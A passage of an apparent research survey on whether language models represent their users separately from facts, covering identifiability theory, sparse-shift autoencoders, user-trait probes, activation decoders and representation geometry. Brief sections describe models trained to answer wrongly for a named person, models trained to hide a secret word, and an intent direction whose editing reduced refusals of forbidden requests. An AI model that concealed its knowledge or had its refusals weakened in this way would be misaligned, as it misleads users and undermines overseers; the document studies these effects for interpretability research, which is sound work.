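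In a simulation with five features and 40 values of the side variable, the features the method recovered had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that didn't use the side variable failed to recover the true features. Khemakhem and colleagues had also claimed that the theorem covers discrete observations, such as words, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. The withdrawal matters less for activations, which are continuous.

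The assumption of independence within each site is likely to fail in real conversations. Doctors on the clinic's site may ask about more serious conditions than patients do, and retired people probably ask about pensions more often on every site. Recording the site removes only the part of a correlation that comes from differences between sites.

### Pairs that share the user or the question

Pairs of observations make it possible to drop the assumption of independence altogether. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden factors into a block that stays the same within each pair, which they call content, and a block that may change, which they call style. The factors can depend on one another in any way. The method trains a network g to give both members of a pair, x and x′, the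 same output, while keeping its outputs as varied as possible from one pair to the next:

loss = E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

Here E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the outputs are. Without the second term, the network could output zero for everything.

At the minimum of this loss, with unlimited data, the output contains all the information about the content block and depends on nothing else. The proof requires continuous factors and a smooth, reversible mapping from factors to observations. It also requires that nearly every combination of factors be possible, that each style factor change in some of the pairs, and that the network's output have as many dimensions as there are content factors. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the output too few dimensions, it held a mixture of the content factors, and when they gave it too many, it also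 contained style information.

For a chatbot, pairs with the same user and different questions would recover what the model represents about the user, and pairs with the same question and different users would recover what it represents about the question. Either kind of pair would recover the variables together as a block, not individually. If the user block contains age, expertise and mood, any reversible scrambling of the three satisfies the theorem, so no single number in the output has to correspond to age.

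In simulations, the learned block explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It also explained 7% of the variation in style when the factors were all independent, and 80% when content partly determined style. The 80% could occur even if the block captured only content, because content then helps predict style. Similarly, a perfect representation of the user would help predict whether a question is about pensions, because retired people are more likely to ask about them. So a probe that predicts the topic from a supposed user block doesn't show that the block contains the topic. The probe needs testing on conversations balanced so that facts about the user don't predict the topic.

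The choice of pairs determines what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also ran tests on computer-generated pictures of objects, pairing two altered versions of each picture. The type of object never changed within a pair, so it should always have been recoverable. But when only the colours were altered, a classifier identified the type just 42% of the time, compared with at least 97% when the pictures were also cropped. Rotating a picture was meant to change only the object's orientation, but it also moved the object. Similarly, rewriting a patient's message as if a doctor had sent it could also shorten the message or slightly change what it asks for.

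### Changes in a few features at a time

Separating age from expertise requires pairs of texts in which some traits change and others don't. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2026), Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use pairs that differ in several unknown concepts, but not in all of them. They subtract one text's activation from the other's and look for a set of directions that can describe each difference using as few of the directions as possible.

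To see why this picks out the right directions, suppose one pair of messages differs by 2 in the user's expertise, another by 3 in the seriousness of the condition, and a third by 1 in expertise and 2 in seriousness.

| Pair | Expertise, seriousness | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user changes | 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Only the condition changes | 0, 3 | 2.12, −2.12 |
| Both change | 1, 2 | 2.12, −0.71 |
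| Non-zero numbers | 4 | 6 |

The true axes need fewer non-zero numbers than the other set to describe the changes in the pairs. If expertise and seriousness had changed together in every pair, both sets would have needed two non-zero numbers per pair, and the data would not have shown which set was the true one.

The theorem has four assumptions. Activations must be a linear function of the concepts. The concepts that vary must have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions. The differences between the two activations in each pair must together span the same space as those directions. For each varying concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must together include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. The method then recovers every concept that varies, up to order and scale. It recovers nothing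 about concepts that never change within a pair.

Yes-or-no properties don't meet the requirement that changes be continuous, and this can matter, as the pensions example shows. If half of the users are retired and a researcher pairs conversations at random, both retirement and topic change in 34% of pairs, only one changes in 32%, and neither changes in 34%. Describing the differences with u and w takes an average of 1.00 non-zero numbers per pair. Using u and the blend u + w takes only 0.84, because retirement and interest in pensions usually change together, so the sparsest description is the wrong one. Choosing pairs that differ in only one property avoids this problem.

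Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders, which combine a few features from a long list to describe each activation instead of each difference. The score is the average correlation between each known concept and its best-matching feature, so a perfect score is 1.

| Test data | Sparse shifts | Ordinary sparse autoencoders | Probe trained with labels |
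|---|---|---|---|
| One concept changes (language) | 0.91 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |

The result for correlated concepts is the most relevant here, and it shows a large advantage over ordinary sparse autoencoders, but the texts were single words. On the more realistic data for sycophancy and misconceptions, the advantage was smaller, and probes trained with labels did better. Labeling is probably still the best option for researchers who already know which trait they are looking for. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that their method always outperforms ordinary sparse autoencoders, and in the language model tests they gave it far more features than the theorem allows.

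A further test suggests that recovering a concept isn't enough to edit it cleanly. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in tense, voice, sentiment and subject, and made positive sentiment increasingly correlated with science. Probes trained with labels kept recovering the concepts until the correlation reached about 0.5, and the sparse-shift method did so throughout. Mueller and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-2B along the best sparse-shift feature for each concept. On average, the effect on the intended concept was only about 0.4 times the combined effect on all the others. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between features.

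### Crossing users with questions

Together, these results suggest a simple experiment in which researchers write each question equally often in the voice of each kind of user. In the smallest version, a retired user and a working user each ask about pensions and about a broken printer.

| | Pensions | Printer |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | u + w | u |
| Working | w | 0 |

Subtracting the bottom row from the top gives u in both columns, and subtracting the right column from the left gives w in both rows. With many users and questions, the researchers can recover the user block from pairs that share a user and the question block from pairs that share a question. To separate one trait from another, they also need users who differ in only some respects, such as two retired people, only one of whom is a financial adviser.

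The four cells also let us check whether the effects of retirement and topic simply add. If they do, retirement has the same effect for both questions. But a model may infer that a retired person asking about pensions wants to know about their own. If this adds another vector, c, to that cell alone, the effect of retirement is u + c for pensions and u for the printer. Balanced data then give the average, u + 0.5c, which doesn't exactly match the effect for either question. In real conversations, the effects probably often don't simply add, because who is asking affects what a question means.

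They can also break the assumption that the content stays fixed. A claim about a mushroom deserves more belief from an expert than from a novice, so part of the model's picture of the world changes along with the user. A method that keeps only what stays the same across users would discard the model's estimate of whether the claim is true, although that estimate is about the mushroom. Facts such as the capital of Australia avoid this problem.

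Switching from pensions to printers changes the subject, the vocabulary and the right answer, so the question block contains much more than whether something is true. Isolating truth requires pairs of claims about the same subject, one true and one false, such as a correct and an incorrect claim about the same country's capital. The same range of users must make both claims.

Existing chat records could supply some of these pairs, since one person often asks several questions and many people ask similar ones. But someone's mood and aims can change between questions, so pairs that share a user would mainly help recover lasting traits. Similar questions from different people also tend to differ in their details. Messages written specifically to form these pairs avoid both problems, although their clues about the user may be more obvious than those in real messages.

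Repeating the analysis and getting the same features would not show that they are the right ones. In the pensions example, the difference of means would be u + 0.6w every time, which still mixes u and w. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish features that stay the same across training runs from those that match the true underlying factors. They consider perfect identifiability generally unrealistic for modern networks, and define approximate versions of both properties with an explicit margin of error.

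### Models that answered wrongly for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used a similar crossed design to separate what a language model represents as true from what it says. The experiment trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes, following plausible rules, when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should approve of 31 + 24 = 65. Training eight models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 "quirky" models.

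When the prompt names Alice, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts might learn either one. Christiano and colleagues described this ambiguity for their reporter. Testing the probe on prompts that name Bob can show which one it learned, because the two answers can differ there. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using the same ranking score as Zhou and Gerych.

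The probes mostly tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that tracked Bob's answers and one that tracked correct answers. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. A probe that tracked Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one that tracked the truth on Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. Contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' label-free method, recovered 54% when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions.

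On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers. But the correct answer was still readable in the final layer. When Mallen and colleagues trained final-layer probes on Bob's prompts with the true answers as labels, the probes scored 0.86, almost the same as on Alice's prompts. Labels that distinguished the truth from the model's answers were enough to find information that a probe trained on ambiguous examples could miss.

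This is good evidence that truth can be read separately from a named person's answers, but it has limits as evidence about users. Bob is a name in the prompt rather than the person asking, and the models learned his mistakes from a small amount of extra training. In one set of questions, Bob took a region's most populous city to be its capital, which resembles the Sydney example, but the models didn't learn that mistake well. The probe that tracked Bob's answers scored 0.89 and the one that tracked the truth scored 0.93, a gap too small to measure recovery reliably.

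Later work has mostly looked for new ways to extract knowledge that a model doesn't express. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovers the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's knowledge, instead of using an outside probe. *MechELK* (2026) includes questions from the quirky models in its tests on newer Llama and Mistral models. All three contrast a model's knowledge with its statements, so a user's mistaken beliefs need a separate test.

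## How well a model's beliefs about its user can be read

Most experiments on user models start with traits such as age and gender, which are easier to label than what a user believes about Australia's capital. In the first sense of "separate", one probe recovers a property of the user and another recovers a fact. These experiments test only the probe for the user. The probes are very accurate, but on the best-known data a program that counts words predicts the traits about as well.

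### Probes for four traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who built the dashboard prototype, trained linear probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few chats come with reliable facts about the people in them, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given trait, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. They ran these conversations through Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained the probes on its activations.

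A *reading* probe uses the activation after an added prompt that asks about the trait, and these probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. A *control* probe uses the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. The control probes, which the researchers also used for steering, were right 91% to 96% of the time. They are probably the better guide to an ordinary conversation, because asking about the user may lead the model to infer something it would not otherwise have represented.

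### What the words alone give away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy needs a language model by training a simple classifier on the text of the same conversations. The classifier counts words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, and learns which of them go with which label.

| Trait | Chance | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
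| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the margin of error of the word-count baseline, and every control probe scores below it. Counting only the user's words gives almost the same results. The published accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, since probes would do just as well on activations that only preserved the user's words. They don't rule one out either, because the role-players wrote these conversations to display the trait, which left a better method almost no room to improve on word counts.

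Garg measures what is left as *headroom*, the gap between what simple features of the text predict (the floor) and the best possible score (the ceiling). A probe's share of the headroom is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, this share is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or a quarter. If the floor rose by one point, to 0.93, the share would drop to a seventh, so the figure means very little when the floor is this close to the ceiling.

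Probes for truth do much better on this test. Garg looked at published probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. Predictions based on word counts were right 49% of the time, which is about chance, and the probes were right 97% of the time, closing 94% of the gap between word counts and perfect accuracy. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to probes for beliefs about the user. Whether a translation is correct depends on knowledge that isn't in the sentence, whereas a chatbot's only evidence about a new user is usually what that user has typed.

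The word counts partly reflect the style of whichever chatbot played the user. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's was right 76% to 90% of the time. For age and socioeconomic status, that is five to seven percentage points worse than a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations. For gender the difference is only one point, so Llama-2-Chat's role-played men and women may be harder to tell apart by their words. The original probes were trained on both sources and could have learned the same habits of style.

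### Cases where counting words should fail

No experiment can remove the influence of the user's words, so useful tests place the same words in sentences that should lead to different conclusions about the user. In their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether the probe for socioeconomic status captures attributes of users or merely attributes of their words. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with a sentence in which George reports that a friend has one, and repeated the comparison with a list of brands from Kia upwards. A linear classifier that counts single words gives "Rolls-Royce" the same weight in both sentences, so replacing Kia with Rolls-Royce raises its estimate of the user's wealth equally in both. A user model should respond strongly to the first sentence and barely at all to the second. In a third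 version, the car belongs to the user's father, which is some evidence about the user.

Viégas and Wattenberg took the results as evidence for a user model. The test is good because it changes whom the words describe while keeping the word that hints at the trait the same. The example of the neighbour who thinks Sydney is the capital helps to isolate a user's belief in a similar way. But the test covers only one trait and a few sentence patterns.

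Changing the user in the middle of a conversation is a similar test, since the first user's words are still there. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tried this with age probes on Llama-3.2 3B. When the conversation announced the switch, the reading moved to the new user's age group immediately. Without an announcement, the move typically took about one turn. A reading based on a count over the whole conversation would mix the two users. The slower adjustment is less informative than the immediate one, because recent words may simply affect the final activation more.

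In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the work to several open-weight chatbots and found linear directions for the same four traits. They also took probes trained on role-played conversations and applied them to Reddit comments by real people who had reported their own gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time without further training, so the habits of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat can't be the whole explanation. Topic could still explain the result, because men and women may comment on different subjects, and without a word-count baseline on the same comments it is hard to know how much the activations added. Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as delicate because of confounding variables.

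The researchers removed non-binary users from the role-played data, partly because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Finding this problem required looking at the data, because a probe's accuracy score would not have shown that the label meant something else.

In the dashboard's user study, Chen and colleagues reported 78% accuracy for 19 real people after six turns of conversation. That is well below the scores for role-played users, though in some of the cases when the probe was counted wrong, it may have correctly read the model's mistaken belief about the user.

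### Learning from the model's own answers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, which takes its labels from the model's own answers about the user, compresses whatever produced those answers into a short list of numbers. The method uses two copies of the same model and leaves both unchanged:

1. Researchers show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the probabilities the model gives to each answer.
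2. They take the activation h at the last token of the conversation, in one middle layer, and multiply it by a matrix A. This turns 4,096 numbers into 128: v = Ah.
3. They give the second copy only the question, without the conversation, and add the 128 numbers to its activation through another matrix B: h̃ = h′ + Bv, where h′ is the second copy's own activation.
4. They adjust A and B until the second copy's answers match the first's.

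The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything specific it gets right about this user must have come through v.

The researchers applied this to three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The 13 attributes they asked about included the user's gender, income, political orientation and trust in AI, and whether the user's intentions are benign. The data were about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, the kind people use to get around a chatbot's safety training.

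Compression lowered macro-F1 only slightly. This score runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare answers as heavily as common ones. Llama, for example, classified 94% of users as university-educated, so a probe that always answered "university" would score well on plain accuracy but not on macro-F1.

| Model | Full activation | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
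| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Probes on random vectors scored 0.32, so nearly everything a linear probe can find about these 13 attributes fits in a thirty-second of the space. The scores are far below Chen and colleagues' accuracies, but these conversations weren't written to display a trait, and the labels are noisier. When the researchers reworded a question or reordered its options, on average only 72% to 78% of the model's answers matched its most common one, compared with 92% to 95% for the user's intent. Some of the probes' errors may therefore come from unstable answers.

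### Stated and natural cues

An easier way to get labelled data is to use messages in which the user states the trait. The same paper built 15,000 of these by putting a sentence like "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request, such as a question about tax returns. Probes trained on these messages were nearly perfect on similar messages but close to useless on the other conversations.

| Probe trained on | Tested on stated cues | Tested on natural conversations |
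|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Chance is about 0.34. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* concludes that a model can represent a stated trait differently from one it infers.

That may be true, but the experiment does not rule out two simpler explanations. Each value of a trait had only four phrasings, and the researchers tested the probes on new requests that reused them, so a probe could score 0.98 by recognizing sentences it had already seen. The two tests also used different labels. For stated cues the label is what the user claims, and for natural conversations it is what the model answers when asked. What the stated-cue probes learned did carry over slightly to natural conversations. On a more forgiving measure, the probability of ranking a conversation with the trait above one without it, they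 scored 0.65 or 0.66, compared with 0.5 for chance.

The data is also only loosely "natural", since more than half the items are adversarial prompts. Still, the result is a warning for experiments that cross users with questions. If every retired user says "I am retired", the probe may find a direction for that statement and miss retired people who never mention it. Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, which spread clues over several turns, seem to be a better compromise, given how well their gender probes transferred to Reddit.

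### The user a model assumes

A model may already represent a particular kind of user before the user has revealed anything. The 128-number vectors have an average cosine similarity of between 0.89 and 0.92 to their overall mean, where 1 means the same direction. Squaring that gives about 0.8, so only about a fifth of a typical vector distinguishes one user from another. Probes applied to the mean classify this default user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but only the "benign" prediction has high confidence, at 98%.

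*What gives you away* shows how a default affects readings of individual users. It repeats Chen and colleagues' probes on another model and finds that a neutral message gets a 0.94 probability of coming from a male user. That is a score of 2.75 on the probe's internal scale, where 0 means even odds. Describing oneself as a "dad of three" adds 2.75, which raises the probability to 0.996. "Mum of three" subtracts 2.75, which lowers it to exactly 0.50. The two phrases are equally strong evidence, but because the default is male, it takes more than "mum of three" for the probe to classify a user as female.

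Every user in the probe's training data had been given a gender to act out, so a neutral message is unlike anything the probe was trained on, and part of the 0.94 could come from the probe's own offset. The default also depends on how researchers ask. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, and the main character was almost always female. With the multiple-choice method, a model from the same family defaulted to male. Llama may have no single default gender, and the result may depend on assumptions built into each question.

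### Agreement between models

The three models in the self-distillation study arrange users in similar ways. The researchers measured this with a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same conversations identically, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. Pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, and shuffling the conversations reduced the score to 0.01.

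They also fitted a single rotation from one model's vectors to another's and applied it to conversations where the two models disagreed about the user. After the rotation, the second model's probe read the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Probes trained on one model therefore partly work on another once the vectors are rotated.

It is less clear that the models share a picture of users specifically. All three processed the same conversations and answered the same 13 questions, so two conversations about programming might lie close together in every model just because of their topic. The training objective doesn't penalize information about the topic in the 128 numbers, and it rewards that information when the topic helps predict the model's answers about the user. Shuffling destroys similarities of topic along with similarities between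 users, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Decoders that describe the user in words

A probe answers one question that a researcher chose beforehand. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, lightly retrained a copy of the model under study to answer questions in English about the original model's activations. This copy, called a *decoder*, receives activations in place of words, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

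Its training labels come from the model's behaviour. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the model has treated the user as living in Japan. Choi and colleagues call this a *revealed belief*. They wrote background prompts that each disclosed one of 80 attributes, paired them with questions whose answers depend on that attribute, and kept the cases where the reply fitted it. For example, the background might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might then ask how many calories to eat.

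The decoder received only the activations for the user's question, which doesn't mention exercise. Counting the words in that question would not help the decoder, so this design answers Garg's objection better than the role-played conversations do. The result shows that information about the user reaches the activations of tokens that don't mention it. The model might still be carrying forward the words of the background prompt without inferring anything from them.

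Real conversations are a harder test. On chats from people who had also completed a survey, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' real genders did. That supports using the model's view as the label. But only two follow-up requests, for a biographical summary and an obituary, revealed beliefs about gender without a heavy bias towards one answer. The researchers found none that worked for other traits or for the 70-billion-parameter model.

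For that larger model, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the correct gender 26% of the time with free-form answers and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. If so, belief self-distillation would have trouble with larger models, because all its labels come from multiple-choice answers.

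Choi and colleagues also warn that matching a model's behaviour doesn't identify its "true" representation of a trait, which may not be well defined. A decoder makes this worse because it is itself a capable language model, and could recover the gist of a conversation from the activations and then make its own guess about the user.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes that guess easier to inspect. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit the answer. After enough training on web text, this decoder was about as accurate as an unrestricted one on gender and age, two traits that neither had been trained on.

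When the background prompt said the user was a woman, the active concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". When it implied that the user was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can use a concept for "Luis" as evidence that the user is a man, but the same concept would presumably also be active in a question about somebody called Luis. A trait can therefore be readable even if no single concept is specifically about the user.

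In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The method uses no questions or user labels. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The descriptions mention users' gender and occupation when the context implies them.

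This method can find a belief that nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Across five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the eventual language of the reply long before the reply began. The researchers counted any reference to the language, so some may reflect a plan to write in that language rather than a belief about the user.

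The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than specific claims, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable. They also note that a language model given the original text would probably score well on all their accuracy tests, which is Garg's point in a different setting.

### Traits mixed with topics

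Intent is the hardest trait to separate from the topic, because a chatbot mostly judges a user's intentions by what the user asks for. In the self-distillation study, the position of v along the intent direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse a forbidden request. But a dangerous request would produce both an "adversarial" reading and a refusal, whether or not the model represented the person separately from the request. Editing the intent direction also reduced refusals of the same requests, but editing a direction for "this request is harmless" might do the same.

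The direction isn't specific to intent either. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational manner had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a single axis on which the model classifies users. The similarity may also partly reflect the data, since an axis that distinguished adversarial prompts from ordinary chats would probably separate high from low scores on all four traits.

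A question about pensions is some evidence that the user is older, so a model's estimate of age should depend partly on topic. A fair test would vary the topic while other clues establish the user's age. Choi and colleagues' background prompts come close because they can put different facts about the user before the same question, but they disclose the trait more plainly than most people do. The Reddit comments and survey chats contain subtler clues, but their topics are not controlled and vary from writer to writer.

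Testing the first sense of separation also requires a probe for a fact, run on the same conversations as the probe for a user trait. Garg's paper covers both truth and user traits, but it runs the truth probes on isolated statements with no user and the trait probes on chats with no labelled facts. Running both on chats in which experts and novices make the same true and false claims would show whether each probe's reading stays the same when the other property changes.

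## Whether a direction for the user is unique

A probe that detects whether a user is a doctor has a list of weights, which give a direction for the user's profession. The model may have other such directions, and the angle between this one and a direction for some fact may not be a property of the model. Either possibility matters for two of the senses of "separate", orthogonal and identifiable.

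### Angles depend on the coordinates

In the earlier toy model, skewing the activation space turned a 45-degree angle into a right angle. Doing the reverse shows how the probes change. Let u = (1, 0) be the direction for the user's expertise and f = (0, 1) the direction for a fact. An activation with 3 units of u and 2 of f is (3, 2). If we send every activation (x, y) to (x + y, y), this one becomes (5, 2). The expertise probe's weights become (1, −1), and it still reads 5 − 2 = 3.

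| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for expertise | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction for the fact | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe for expertise | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for the fact | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Expertise probe applied to the fact direction | 0 | 0 |

The angle between the directions falls from 90 degrees to 45, but the last row doesn't change. Rewriting the activations with an invertible matrix A turns a direction v into Av and a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, so the product w·v stays the same. In the rewritten version, even the direction and the probe for expertise are 45 degrees apart. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that steering vectors and probe weights are different kinds of object, although both are lists of the same length.

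The last row also determines whether two properties can be read separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that each feature's probe must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the directions need not be orthogonal to one another. Suppose several features have orthogonal directions of length 1, and each probe equals its feature's direction. Now add 3 units of one extra vector to every direction and 3 units of another to every probe, where the extra vectors are orthogonal to each other and to everything else. Any two features now have a cosine of 0.9, and each feature has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe, but every reading is unchanged. So the cosine of 0.91 among four user traits in the self-distillation study doesn't by itself establish that the model treats them as one trait.

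The vectors in this construction are about three times as long as they need to be. Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and probes have lengths close to 1, and the readings are accurate, different features must be nearly orthogonal. If training favours short vectors, near-right angles could result from that rather than from any separation between users and facts.

### Where a transformer allows this freedom

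In the middle layers, normalization prevents most such rewriting. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their rewritten versions have lengths 1 and 1.41, so RMSNorm would shrink the second more. The amount of shrinking varies between activations, so no fixed change to the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

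Rotations don't have this problem, since they don't change lengths. *ARO* (2026) explains that a model computes exactly the same function if one rotation is applied consistently to its embeddings, all its layers and its output weights. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, but *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows how to move those multipliers into neighbouring layers before rotating. Another common method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the activation's coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites it as RMSNorm plus that subtraction, so models that use LayerNorm can be rotated in the same way.

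An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product, so any invertible linear change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this among the exact symmetries of transformers.

| Where researchers read the vector | Changes that leave the outputs alone | Does the angle have a fixed value? |
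|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotation and uniform scaling | Yes |
| Queries and keys in a head | Any invertible map, or a smaller set with rotary position encoding | No |
| Last vector before the output probabilities | Any invertible map | No |

The difference can have practical effects. One method for saving memory discards stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that this method can discard keys for different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

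Most work on user models reads the residual stream, where the angle between a user direction and a fact direction has a fixed value for a given trained model. One objection to the whole discussion is therefore that researchers study one particular model, and its angles are facts about it. The paper accepts this but argues that attributing an angle to more than one training run requires evidence that it is stable across runs. That seems right, although someone who only wants to edit one chatbot doesn't need the wider claim.

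### What the output probabilities determine

At the output, a model multiplies its last vector for the text, f(x), by a vector for each possible next token, g(y), and converts the results into probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

The probabilities depend only on the products, so changing f and compensating in g leaves them the same. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows how much f can change in this way. Suppose two models have vectors of the same length and give identical probabilities after every possible text. Suppose also that one model's text vectors span all the available dimensions, and that the differences between its token vectors do too. Then an invertible matrix converts one model's text vectors into the other's. This special case is adapted from earlier work by Roeder and colleagues.

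This ambiguity is much smaller than the one in the general theorems on unlabelled data, which allow any smooth mixing of the features. If a linear probe reads the user's profession from one model's last vector, an adjusted linear probe can read it from the other's. The angle between the direction for profession and the direction for a fact may still differ between the two models.

Their main theorem drops the spanning condition and allows the two models' vectors to have different dimensions. A linear map then connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities, and the remaining parts can differ in any way. Under suitable conditions, some linear properties hold either for all models with the same output probabilities or for none of them. For example, if a model's vector at the end of a conversation linearly determines how it would answer the appended question "Is this user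 a doctor?", then the same is true of every model with the same output probabilities.

In practice, no two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. The theorem also treats f and g as unrestricted functions, but a transformer's layers are restricted. It applies only to the last vector. The theorem matches directions between models without identifying which one is the user's, so the labels and balanced comparisons are still necessary.

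### Choosing how to measure the angle

If the ordinary angle at the output is arbitrary, researchers could choose a measure with some connection to meaning. Park and colleagues start from concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Their *causal inner product* is any way of multiplying two directions that gives zero for every such pair. In the rewritten example, this formula does so for expertise and the fact:

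⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ + 2a₂b₂

For a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), it gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the two directions are orthogonal again.

Finding such a formula for a real model by listing thousands of concepts would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, they can estimate the inner product from the covariance of the model's token vectors:

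⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b

Even this isn't unique, because with d dimensions the requirement leaves d numbers free, and the researchers know of no principle for choosing them. Replacing the final 2 with 5 in the small formula above keeps expertise and the fact orthogonal, but lowers the cosine between expertise and an equal blend of the two from 0.71 to 0.45.

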